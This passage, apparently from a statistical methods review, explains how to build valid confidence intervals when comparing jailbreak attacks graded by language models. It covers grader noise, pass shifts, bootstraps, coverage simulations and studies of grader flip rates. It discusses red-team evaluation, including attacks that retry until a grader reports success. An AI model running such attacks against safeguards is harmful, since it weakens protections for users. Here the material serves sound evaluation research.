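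The grader may be noisier on some behaviours than on others. With pass-or-fail scoring it has to be, since a response that passes half the time has a noise variance of 0.25 and one that passes 95% of the time has a variance of 0.0475. But the errors must be independent across responses once the responses are fixed, so that an error on one response provides no information about the errors on the others.

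The law also covers studies that collect several responses per attacked behaviour. With *R* responses, each graded *G* times, the variance is

true behaviour variation / *n* + response noise / (*nR*) + grader variance / (*nRG*).

Zhu and colleagues derive the same nested sum for their tasks. In the earlier invented example, the behaviour variance of 0.16 consisted of 0.10 from true variation between behaviours and 0.06 from response noise. With three grades per attacked behaviour, grading one response three times gives ± 0.116, and grading three responses once each gives ± 0.102. The bootstrap still resamples only whole behaviours, keeping all their responses and grades. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, describe this as common practice when one source of variation is nested within another.

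### Assumptions and how to check them

All these calculations assume that the behaviours are independent draws, or at least that the researcher has put related ones in the same cluster. If the 50 behaviours were 25 requests, each worded in two ways, and both wordings had the same behaviour effect, the correct interval would be ± 0.159 instead of ± 0.114. A researcher can check for this by grouping near-copies and recalculating the variance with Miller's clustered formula for paired differences. The formula takes the sum of each cluster's deviations from the overall average, squares it, adds the squares across clusters and divides by *n*². If the result is much larger than the ordinary variance, the behaviours were not independent.

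Grading errors must also have no shared causes, such as drift, batch effects or a change of model version. The researcher can test for these by comparing the averages of the five passes. If the errors are independent, these averages should have a variance of about 0.045 / 50 = 0.0009. An observed variance well above this suggests that the grades within a pass shifted together. The test is weak, because with five passes the observed variance has to exceed about 2.4 times the expected value to be significant at the 5% level. If whole passes shifted with a standard deviation of 0.03, the test would fail to detect the shifts about 70% of the time.

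Preventing shared errors is therefore better than relying on finding them afterwards. Shuffling the order of the responses in every pass stops drift from affecting the same behaviours each time. Recording the grader's version and including a few fixed responses in every batch make a change in the grader easier to spot.

A third assumption is that the grader's bias is the same for both attacks, so that it cancels in the paired difference. In Zhu and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2's scores on MT-Bench's ten-point scale were 1.04 points below the average of five graders for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.71 points below it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a comparison of those two models, most of GPT-5.2's strictness would cancel, but a third of a point in Claude's favour would remain. Regrading can't reveal such a bias, but comparing the grader with human labels separately for each attack can.

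Because both attacks faced the same requests, the calculation must use paired differences. For success rates of 0.40 and 0.32 from a single pass, adding the two variances gives ± 0.188, compared with ± 0.126 from the paired differences. Adding is correct only when the attacks used separate, unrelated sets of behaviours. Pairing also works when a grader scores A's and B's responses side by side and so makes correlated errors, because the variance of the differences already reflects that correlation.

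The last assumption is that the grader did not also select the responses. Some attacks make repeated attempts and stop when a grader reports success. Suppose the grader marks a harmless response as a success one time in ten by chance. An attack with up to ten attempts per behaviour would then record a success on 65% of behaviours even if every response were harmless. If the grader scored the selected responses again, it would mark only 10% of them as successes. The errors in the original grades do not average to zero, because the attack kept the responses on which the grader erred in the attack's favour.

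Grading the selected responses again removes this effect of chance, so a study should never reuse the grades that guided the selection. However, if the grader consistently overrates some kind of response, a search guided by its scores may find that kind, and the same grader will overrate it again. The study then needs a different grader or a human check.

### A shift shared by a whole grading pass

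When a whole pass can shift, the behaviour interval is too narrow and the researcher really does need to combine two sources. The model for the paired differences gains a term *p*(*g*), which is the same for every behaviour in pass *g*:

*d*(*i*, *g*) = *δ* + *b*(*i*) + *p*(*g*) + *e*(*i*, *g*).

Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every behaviour appears in every pass. If the terms are independent, the variance of the average is

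behaviour variance / *n* + pass variance / *G* + grader variance / (*nG*).

Owen gives a more general version that also covers tables with missing entries. The only new term is the pass term. Resampling behaviours misses it because the shift moves all the behaviour averages by the same amount, which leaves the spread between them unchanged.

With shifts that have a standard deviation of 0.03, as before, the pass term is 0.0009 / 5 = 0.00018 and the correct interval is ± 0.117. This matches the double-counted interval by coincidence, but here the extra 0.00018 comes from a real source of uncertainty that the behaviour interval left out. The gap is clearer with 500 behaviours, where the correct interval is ± 0.045 but resampling behaviours would give ± 0.036. With five passes, the interval can't be narrower than ± 0.026, however many behaviours the researcher adds.

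#### The two-way correction

With at least two passes, the researcher can estimate the total by combining three quantities:

two-way variance = behaviour-based variance + pass-based variance − overlap.

The behaviour-based variance is the usual one, the variance of the 50 behaviour averages divided by 50. In the example its expected value is 0.00338. The pass-based variance is the variance of the five pass averages divided by 5. Its expected value is 0.00036, with 0.00018 from the pass term and 0.00018 from grader noise. Adding the two variances counts grader noise twice, so we subtract the overlap of 0.00018. The result is 0.00356, which matches the crossed formula.

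To estimate the overlap, she takes each of the 250 differences, subtracts its behaviour average and its pass average, and adds back the overall average. She sums the squares of these remainders and divides by (*n* − 1)(*G* − 1) = 196 to estimate the grader variance, then divides that estimate by *nG* = 250. Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of remainder to estimate noise when several graders score every response.

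A common version of two-way clustering sets the overlap equal to the variance from treating all 250 differences as independent. This makes little difference in a table with many rows and columns, but it is a bad choice for five passes because that variance also contains a fifth of the behaviour term. In the invented study, it would give an interval of about ± 0.106, which is narrower than the uncorrected ± 0.114 even though the correction is meant to widen it.

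If the pass-based variance is smaller than the overlap, the data contain no evidence of a pass shift. The correction would then reduce the behaviour-based variance, so it is safer to use that variance uncorrected.

#### The pigeonhole bootstrap

Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap resamples behaviours and passes separately, then keeps the grade for each pairing of a drawn behaviour with a drawn pass. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives the details for participants and test items. In a jailbreak comparison, a behaviour drawn twice and a pass drawn three times would contribute six copies of their shared grade. The two-level bootstrap instead draws grades afresh within each behaviour, so it does not preserve a shift common to all the grades in a pass.

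Owen and Eckles cite a proof by McCullagh that no resampling method from a very broad class gives an unbiased variance estimate for such a table, even in the simplest balanced case. The pigeonhole bootstrap counts the noise of individual grades about three times, so its variance estimate would be about three times too large if that noise were the only source of variation. The excess is small when behaviour and pass effects dominate, even if some behaviours or passes vary more than others. For the invented study with pass shifts, the pigeonhole bootstrap gives ± 0.120, close to the correct ± 0.117.

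These results depend on having many behaviours and many passes. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the method becomes valid as the number of clusters grows in every dimension. Owen and Eckles warn that their approximations can break down in a complete table when one factor has few levels, as in a study with five grading passes. Resampling five passes with replacement captures, on average, only four-fifths of the pass variance. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for an effect estimated from five values, where the *t* distribution gives 2.78. Together, these two errors would make the pigeonhole interval only about 63% as wide as it should be if pass shifts were the main source of uncertainty.

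Owen suggests reducing the excess by subtracting twice the variance of the bootstrap that treats every observation as independent, though he notes that the result may be negative. This correction suits tables as large as Netflix's, but in the invented study it would give ± 0.090, which is much too narrow.

Educational testing has the same problem, with pupils and test questions in place of behaviours and passes. Tong and Brennan (2021) propose explicit corrections for designs with two or more sources of uncertainty, and rules for choosing a bootstrap based on which variance the researcher wants to estimate. They call their recommendations tentative and leave the extension to right-or-wrong scores for further work, so they did not test their methods on data like pass-or-fail jailbreak scores. For a study with only a few passes, the two-way formula with the noise-only overlap is the better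 choice.

#### When the shift cancels

Shifts that affect both attacks equally cancel, and the variance of whatever remains in the paired difference is

variance of A's shift + variance of B's shift − 2 × covariance of the shifts.

The size of this term depends largely on how the researcher organises the grading. Suppose each attack's average score shifts between grading runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If she grades A's responses on Monday and B's on Tuesday, the shifts are unrelated and their difference has a variance of 0.005. With one pass, the correct interval is then ± 0.187 instead of ± 0.126, and she could not detect the error from the data. If she shuffles both attacks' responses into the same run and the shifts have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.0005.

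Even in a shared run, a grader that is equally strict with both attacks may not shift their scores equally. If ten of A's 50 responses barely pass but only two of B's do, a stricter grading run that fails half of these borderline responses lowers A's success rate by 0.10 and B's by 0.02. The difference falls by 0.08, which is A's entire lead. A graded score is less sensitive to this than a pass-or-fail score, but an attack with more borderline responses is still affected more by changes in the grader.

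The crossed formula also applies when each pass uses a different grader. The pass variance then describes how much graders disagree about A's lead. Zhu and colleagues multiply the corresponding term by (*T* − *K*) / (*T* − 1), where *K* is the number of graders used out of a panel of *T*. If the whole panel grades everything and the claim concerns only that panel, the term is zero. A change of grader version is harder to fit into the formula. If three passes use an old version and two use a new one, the study has tried only two versions, so reporting the difference between A and B under each version is more informative than treating the five passes as independent.

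### Choosing the calculation

The following procedure assumes that a researcher has saved the responses and kept every grade.

1. **State the claim.** For a claim about how the same grader would score the saved responses again, use the grader-only interval and stop here. For a claim about these exact behaviours, collect several new responses to each and use the variation within behaviours. For a claim about other behaviours of the same kind, continue.

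2. **Find out whether the grader helped to select the responses.** If it did, discard the grades that guided the selection and grade the selected responses again, preferably with a different grader.

3. **Subtract B's score from A's on every behaviour in every pass.** If the attacks used unrelated sets of behaviours, calculate the variance for each attack separately and add the two.

4. **Average the differences on each behaviour over the passes behind the reported result.** If the headline figure comes from one pass, use that pass alone.

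5. **Calculate the behaviour interval.** Divide the variance of the behaviour averages by *n* and take the square root to get the standard error. A bootstrap should draw whole behaviours with all their grades. If the list contains near-copies or other related requests, use the clustered formula or draw whole clusters. Do not add a grader term.

6. **Look for a shift between passes.** Compare the pass averages, and check the records for changes of version or separate runs for A and B. If a shift is plausible and there are at least two passes, apply the two-way correction with the noise-only overlap. With few passes, use a larger multiplier than 1.96 when the pass term makes up much of the total. With only one pass the data can't provide an estimate of the shift, so say that the interval leaves it out.

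7. **Separate the variances only if the target or the design changes.** This is necessary for projecting the precision of a study with a different number of passes, or for a claim about a finite list from which the behaviours are a random sample. Remove grader noise from the behaviour variance first, then add the grader term for the new design.

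## Experiments that repeat the grading and resample the prompts

Most experiments that measure grader noise alongside prompt sampling use general benchmarks. Typically, a language model grades summaries of official documents or answers to everyday questions to rank models. A few experiments use safety tests, but none of the experiments below compares two jailbreaks on the same behaviours.

The same arithmetic applies to jailbreak grading, with behaviours in place of prompts. The finding that a grader can change its verdict on identical text, even at a temperature of zero, also applies. The measured percentages carry over less well because they depend on how many responses lie close to the grader's cut-off. An attack that mostly produces flat refusals or full instructions will yield few borderline responses, while one that produces garbled or half-compliant text may yield many.

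### Ten grading passes at temperature zero

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) used stored answers from ten models to test the common assumption among researchers that fixing a grader's version and setting its temperature to zero makes it repeatable. On Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the grader compared each model's answer with a fixed reference answer and chose the better one or declared a tie. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10.

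Four graders each made ten passes over the stored answers on Google's cloud platform. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the principal grader, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers never changed, so every difference between passes came from the grading.

Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the chance that two passes disagree about the same item, averaged over all items. For MT-Bench, a flip occurs when the passes differ on which of two models scored higher or on whether the models tied.

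| Grader | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The flips were concentrated in a minority of items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten passes on 12.5% of the comparisons. Within that group, two passes disagreed 39.6% of the time. That rate would be 20% if every item had one dissenting pass and 56% if every item split evenly, so many of these items were close calls. Only 26% of them had a lone dissenting pass. The other graders had disagreement rates between 34% and 40% on the items where their verdicts changed, so the graders differed mainly in how many items they flipped on.

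A pilot on 80 prompts tested whether a preference for the first or second position could explain the flips. Haiku's flip rate was almost the same in both orders, at 2.86% and 2.89%, and the same model won either way. But one model was clearly stronger, so the pilot can't rule out a position effect between closely matched answers.

With pass-or-fail scoring, a flip rate converts into the grader variance used in the earlier sections. If a response passes with probability *p*, its score has a noise variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and two gradings of it disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the variance of one score is half the flip rate. If both attacks' responses have the same flip rate, the grader variance of the paired difference equals that flip rate. The invented study of 50 behaviours had a grader variance of 0.045, which corresponds to a flip rate of 4.5%, close to Gemini's.

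If behaviour variance stays at that study's 0.16, a single pass by a grader with Haiku's Arena-Hard flip rate would give an interval of ± 0.111. Gemini's rate would give ± 0.127, and Sonnet 4.5's rate on AlpacaEval 2 would give ± 0.141. The interval widens by about a quarter between almost no grader noise and the highest verdict flip rate in the table.

The true flip rates may be higher, because Ayyagari did not turn off the platform's caching. Stored replies make a grader look more consistent than it is, as in Anand's experiment. If the platform cached Haiku's replies more often than the others', some of the large gap between graders would be due to caching. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform allows, and a larger budget could have made it either more or less stable.

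### Resampling prompts, passes or both

The noise in Gemini's grading mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts. The top model, top three and top five in its ranking stayed the same in all ten passes. Closely matched models lower down could still swap places. For example, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with AlpacaEval win rates of 0.396 and 0.393, did so in four of the ten passes.

Other rankings changed more. On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5's top three differed between the two passes in at least 51% of the possible pairs. Even a very consistent grader can reorder models that have nearly equal scores. Haiku's flip rate was tiny, but its top five differed in at least 36% of the pairs because two models were almost level around fifth place.

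These results concern the same prompts each time. To find out how much the ranking depends on the choice of prompts, Ayyagari ran a paired bootstrap on each of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ten-model ranking. A pair counted as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of 20,000 resamples. The bootstrap had three versions:

- **Prompt-only:** average the ten verdicts on each prompt, then resample the prompts. This imitates a grader with almost no noise.
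- **Run-only:** keep the prompts fixed and draw one of the ten verdicts for each. This isolates the noise of a single grading pass.
- **Combined:** resample the prompts, then draw one verdict for each prompt drawn.

The combined version suits a ranking based on a single pass. An earlier version of the analysis averaged all ten passes in the inner step, which understated the noise of a single pass.

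| Benchmark and grader | Prompt-only | Run-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
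| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

For Gemini on Arena-Hard, one source of variance leaves six pairs unresolved, the other leaves three, and the two combined leave six. The counts don't add the way the variances do because the same close pairs tend to be unresolved under both sources.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the difference between two models has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points from prompt sampling and 0.5 points from a single grading pass. A lead smaller than about 1.645 standard errors fails the 95% test and is unresolved. The threshold is therefore about 2.5 points with prompt sampling alone and 0.8 points with grading noise alone. Combining the two gives a standard error of √(1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.58 points, which raises the threshold only to 2.6. A lead of half a point is unresolved in all three versions. The combined count of unresolved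 leads exceeds the prompt-only count only if some lead falls between 2.5 and 2.6 points. In the table this happens once, for Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard.

Ayyagari concludes that prompt sampling causes most of the uncertainty about neighbouring positions, and that a perfectly consistent grader would leave nearly as many pairs unresolved. The table supports this, but counts of pairs are a crude measure. On Arena-Hard, grading noise alone leaves three pairs unresolved for both Haiku and Gemini, although Gemini flips nearly 40 times as often. If Haiku's flips were spread evenly over the models, the two models in each of its three pairs would have to be within one or two prompts of each other out of 500. The counts also depend on which ten models are ranked, since more closely matched models would leave more pairs unresolved under any grader.

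Gemini's flip rate implies that, for a typical pair of models on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, the standard error from a single grading pass is roughly one percentage point at most. Ayyagari regards leads of less than three points on that benchmark as unsupported. A jailbreak comparison with 50 behaviours has a tenth as many items, so the standard errors from grading and from behaviour sampling would both be about three times as large if the variances were similar.

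### What a regrading interval says about a ranking

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives a more direct example of a grader-only interval. It ranked 39 models on summarising documents, answering questions and extracting topics, and then examined how reliable those rankings were. The grader, GPT-4o Mini at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, graded a sample of 200 instances per task ten times each.

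On a scale from 0 to 1, the 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 wide for factual correctness, 0.011 for matching topics, 0.014 for faithfulness to the source text and 0.021 for noise sensitivity. These are full widths, so the largest corresponds to about ±0.01. The intervals seem to describe one grading pass, not the average of ten. The typical standard deviation of repeated faithfulness scores on one instance was 0.043, which would give a width of about 0.012 for a single pass over 200 instances, close to the reported 0.014.

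Dalerci and colleagues point out that these widths are similar to the gaps between neighbouring models, and advise readers to treat the rankings as broad tiers. The widths are too small for comparing two models, because each model's score has its own grading noise. If the noise is independent, the interval for the difference is √2 times as wide, or between ± 0.006 and ± 0.015 for 200 instances. A lead smaller than that could easily disappear if the same grader scored the same outputs again.

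A larger lead would probably survive another grading pass, but it might still disappear with other documents. To measure that uncertainty, Dalerci and colleagues resampled the instances within each dataset. The median interval for a model's task score was 0.015 wide for summarisation, 0.028 for question answering and 0.037 for topic extraction. Comparing 0.015 with the regrading width of 0.021 doesn't show that grading noise is the larger problem, because a task score combines several metrics and datasets, while each regrading width is for one metric on 200 instances. Adding the two kinds of interval would count grading noise twice, since the resampled scores already contain it.

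By this measure, only seven of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models had non-overlapping intervals on summarisation, two on question answering and one on topic extraction. These counts probably understate the benchmark's precision. Ayyagari warns that checking whether two models' individual intervals overlap exaggerates the number of ties. Because all the models were tested on the same instances, intervals for the paired differences would probably have separated more neighbours.

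Intervals from repeated runs alone, like those that Wang criticised in the Terminal-Bench paper, are by contrast too narrow. The repeated runs in that paper are new attempts by AI agents, not regradings. Messing compared 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. All 16 pairs overlapped once the intervals also covered the choice of tasks and of harness, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. Messing advises treating intervals from reruns alone as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

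### Safety graders near the cut-off

Grading in safety tests is closer to jailbreak grading because the verdict is usually pass or fail. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, open-source safety evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature when it called its grader, so the provider silently used its default of 1.0. Across 20 identical runs, some items near the decision boundary had disagreement rates of up to about 50%.

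Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the grader choose the most probable token at every step, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two providers and found that one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict at this setting. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, don't offer a temperature setting.

These seven items were borderline cases, so their flip rate doesn't represent the average for a whole safety test. One response that gets each verdict half the time can move the ASR of a 50-behaviour study by 2 percentage points from one grading run to the next. A few such responses could decide a close comparison, but they would matter little if one attack led by 20 points. The researcher needs to know what share of the responses is borderline, and Tamba's experiment was not designed to measure that.

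*Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of language models that judge which of two responses is safer, also found that votes changed between runs at temperature zero. It traces these changes partly to small random variations in the software that runs the models. Variations this small alter a vote only when the grader rates the two responses almost equally, so a changed vote may mean that they are about equally safe. The paper recommends averaging repeated runs. For a pass-or-fail jailbreak grader, averaging would give a borderline response a score near one half, whereas a single run would record either a success or a failure.

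All of these experiments kept the responses fixed and so excluded response noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how consistently models refuse 876 harmful prompts when the random seed and temperature change. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0. A single grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored the responses, so some flips may come from the grading. The percentages are also not directly comparable with Ayyagari's, because studies calculate flip rates differently.

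### Noise in one score and noise in an average

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found much more grader noise than Ayyagari did. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, graded pairs of answers to 29 questions at the default temperature of 1.0. For each question they made 50 choices between the two answers and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in the scores, and repeated scoring of the same question accounted for 44.7%.

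The flip rate for the choices averaged 13.6%, counting a flip as a vote against the majority, as Yagubyan does. Ayyagari's definition is different and would give a rate between about 14% and 24% on the same data, assuming each question's votes split between two outcomes. Setting the temperature to zero reduced Yagubyan's rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

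The noise share in a jailbreak comparison is unlikely to be 44.7%. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little real variation between questions and so increased the noise share. In the invented jailbreak study, grader noise makes up 22% of the variance of a single paired difference. Some of the 44.7% may also reflect differences between the two graders rather than repeat noise, because it is higher than the share implied by either grader's own reliability coefficient (about 42% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini).

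Zhu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had five models answer MT-Bench's 80 questions and then grade all the answers. Each grader has an offset, meaning its average score is consistently higher or lower than the panel's. When a study picks one of the five graders at random, these offsets account for more than 94% of the variance of a model's average score, so repeat noise accounts for very little of it.

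The two results are compatible because they describe different quantities. Yagubyan divides up the variance of single scores, and Zhu and colleagues that of an average over 80 questions. Their estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five models, show how the shares change:

| Source of variation | Variance of one score | Share | Variance of the 80-question average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
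| Questions | 1.530 | 36% | 0.019 | 2% |
| Responses | 0.266 | 6% | 0.003 | under 1% |
| Grader's offset | 0.947 | 22% | 0.947 | 96% |
| Remaining noise | 1.486 | 35% | 0.019 | 2% |

The remaining noise includes repeat noise and variation in how each grader scores particular questions or responses. Its variance in a single score is larger than the offset variance, but averaging over 80 questions divides it by 80. Averaging does not reduce the offset, because it is the same on every question. A grader with an offset of half a point too low will still score half a point too low on average, whether over 80 questions or 8,000.

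Adding prompts reduces repeat noise and prompt-sampling noise at the same rate, so repeat noise stays the same share of the two combined. With a single pass, Yagubyan's share would remain 44.7% however many questions the test had. Extra passes would reduce it, to about 7% with ten passes.

Whether the offset belongs in an interval depends on the claim. The 96% applies when one grader is used to test a claim about the average of all five. If the claim is only that attack A has a higher ASR under a named grader, the grader is fixed and its offset adds no variance, but another grader might give a different result.

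### How much of the offset survives a comparison

Grader offsets affect jailbreak comparisons less than those percentages suggest, because a constant offset cancels when the same grader scores both attacks. For example, grader offsets also dominate the variance of scores on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, yet Zhu and colleagues found that four of their five graders ranked the models in the same order.

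Grader offsets do not always cancel completely. On MT-Bench, the top two models were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, with panel averages of 8.75 and 8.72. Across the five graders, the variance of the average score was 0.435 for Gemini and 0.339 for GPT-5.2. The variance of the difference between the two scores, calculated from the published averages, was 0.064, so most of the offset cancelled. But the standard deviation of that difference was still 0.25 points, several times the 0.03-point gap between the models. The variance of the difference was also about twice the variance from questions, responses and remaining noise combined.

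Nearly all of the graders' disagreement about GPT-5.2 and Gemini comes from GPT-5.2, which put its own answers 0.47 points ahead, while the other four graders put Gemini ahead by between 0.11 and 0.19. More questions or more grading passes would not remove this preference. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly picked one grader at random to do all the grading, its top model differed from the panel's 49% to 51% of the time, whether each question received five grades or 50. Rotating the five graders reduced that rate to 20% with five grades per question and 0.2% with 50.

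Ayyagari found the same contrast between repeating a grader and replacing it. Of 15 orderings that readers might expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in all 10 of Gemini's passes, but only 8 held in every pass of every grader that scored them. Gemini was the only grader to place Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. That might be a preference for its own answers, but a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the graders may have differed in how they treated incomplete answers.

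Graders can also disagree about which individual responses are better. Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 score the same 200 outputs on each metric. The typical standard deviation of an output's scores was 0.100 to 0.221 across different graders, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 across repeated scores from one grader. The standard deviation between graders was thus two to four times as large as that within one grader, and the variance was roughly five to 17 times as large.

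The graders also ranked the outputs differently, so a constant offset cannot explain all of their disagreement. In high-disagreement cases on the faithfulness metric, GPT-4o Mini marked an answer down unless the source stated a causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. In jailbreak grading, a grader that requires explicit instructions would mark down an attack that hides them in a story, so its strictness would not cancel out when attacks are compared.

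### Shares of variance in a safety benchmark

Messing made the measurement closest to a jailbreak study, using 36 prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark and responses from four models. Dropping three refusals by the tested models left 141 responses. Three grading models scored these under five wordings of the grading prompt, with eight repeats. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and the variance was concentrated in the other 6%, where the graders disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

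Differences between graders made up 43.8% of the variance of the average safety score. Disagreement between graders about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the grading prompt affected their scores added 12.4%. Differences between items within a hazard category contributed 20.8%. Repeat noise was large for individual items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' data. Repeat noise also varied greatly by subject, from a variance of 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, so a flip rate measured on one kind of harmful request may not apply to another.

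The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three graders. When Messing left out each grader in turn, the total from the three grader-related sources ranged from 68% to 83%, compared with 73% for the full panel. The finding that grader choice matters far more than repeated grading is therefore more certain than any single percentage.

These estimates also indicate where extra grading is worth paying for. Messing projects that using three graders and three prompt wordings, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Keeping three graders but using five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

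When a test needs no grading model, the choice of questions contributes most to the variance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 3%. Messing found that asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a pilot study that used the same budget first for more questions and then for more prompt wordings.

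The AILuminate shares describe an average safety score, so much of the 43.8% would cancel in a comparison of two attacks scored by the same grader. Any tendency of the grader to favour one attack's responses would remain. Messing's model has no term for the corresponding tendency to favour one tested model, so its shares cannot measure this effect. A researcher could estimate it by having several graders score both attacks' responses to the same behaviours and comparing A's lead under each grader.

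## Simulations that test whether the intervals cover the true value

In the experiments so far, nobody knew the true difference between the systems, so they couldn't check whether an interval contained it. In a coverage simulation, the programmer chooses the true difference and the size of each source of noise, and a computer uses them to generate thousands of artificial studies. For each study, the computer builds an interval from the data a real researcher would have, then checks whether it contains the true difference. The share of intervals that do is the method's coverage. For a 95% interval, coverage well below 95% usually means the intervals are too narrow, and coverage well above 95% means they are wider than necessary.

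To simulate the invented jailbreak study, the computer would start from a true difference of 0.08, draw 50 behaviour effects with a variance of 0.16 and 250 grading errors with a variance of 0.045, and average the results. Averages like this are roughly normally distributed, so a short calculation can replace the simulation:

coverage ≈ probability that a standard normal variable lies within ± (half-width / true standard error).

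The true standard error of the estimated difference over all behaviours of this kind is 0.058. The grader-only interval extends 0.026 either side of the estimate, or 0.45 standard errors, so it would cover the true difference about 35% of the time if the estimate is normally distributed around that difference.

| Study | Interval | Half-width | Coverage of the population difference |
|---|---|---|---|
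| Five passes | Grader-only | 0.026 | 35% |
| Five passes | 250 grades pooled as independent | 0.056 | 67% |
| Five passes | Fixed test set | 0.073 | 79% |
| Five passes | Behaviour | 0.114 | 95% |
| Five passes | Behaviour, grader noise counted twice | 0.117 | 96% |
| One pass, noisy grader | Behaviour | 0.124 | 95% |
| One pass, noisy grader | Behaviour, grader noise counted twice | 0.166 | 99% |

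The grader-only interval still covers its own target, the average over endless regradings of the saved responses, about 95% of the time. But if A and B were equally effective over the whole population and the variances stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero in about 65% of studies.

Increasing the number of grading passes from five to 20 lowers coverage from 35% to 18% for the grader-only interval and from 67% to 38% for the pooled interval.

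Coverage of 99% means the intervals are wider than they need to be. With the noisy grader, a researcher who counts the noise twice would need 90 behaviours to get an interval as narrow as the correct one from 50.

### Simulations that resample only the repeats

Published simulations show the same sharp drop in coverage when an interval ignores the choice of test items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) simulated tests of code-writing models with 99 problems and five runs per problem. Intervals based only on variation between runs contained the mean for the wider population of problems in 11% to 46% of datasets, depending on which model's results the simulation imitated. Bootstrap intervals that resampled the problems contained it in 94% to 96%.

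D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, simulated AI agents that operate phone apps. Their artificial benchmark had 15 apps, eight tasks per app, 27 configurations of each task (such as different user data or starting screens) and three attempts at each configuration. Resampling only the attempts gave 17% coverage. Resampling the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and also resampling the tasks raised it to 95%. These figures come from only 200 simulated studies, so they could be off by several percentage points, but the gaps between them are far larger.

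Both simulations repeat the model's attempts, which corresponds to generating new responses in a jailbreak comparison. Regrading saved responses varies even less of the study, because the responses also stay fixed.

### Indeed's comparison of five bootstraps

In July 2026 the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of five bootstrap methods on its engineering blog. The simulated model assigned one of four labels to each input and was right 70% of the time, and the aim was to estimate this single-run accuracy. Each setting had 2,000 artificial studies with 5,000 bootstrap samples apiece, so the coverage figures are accurate to about one percentage point. These are the results for 200 inputs, with five runs per input except in the first row:

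| What the bootstrap resamples | Coverage | Full width |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with only one run each | 96.0% | 0.127 |
| Inputs, then one of the five runs for each | 100.0% | 0.127 |
| Whole inputs, keeping all five runs | 95.2% | 0.059 |
| Inputs, then five runs for each | 98.9% | 0.078 |
| Inputs, after replacing the five runs with their most common label | 0.0% | 0.089 |

Keeping all five runs together gave the narrowest interval and the right coverage. The two methods that resample each input's runs gave intervals that were too wide, for the reasons derived earlier. For the two-level bootstrap, the earlier formula predicts an interval 1.31 times as wide as the correct one and coverage of 99.0%, almost exactly what Indeed found.

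The majority label failed because it changes the estimand. With two possible labels and a model that is right 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, so the interval is centred on the wrong value.

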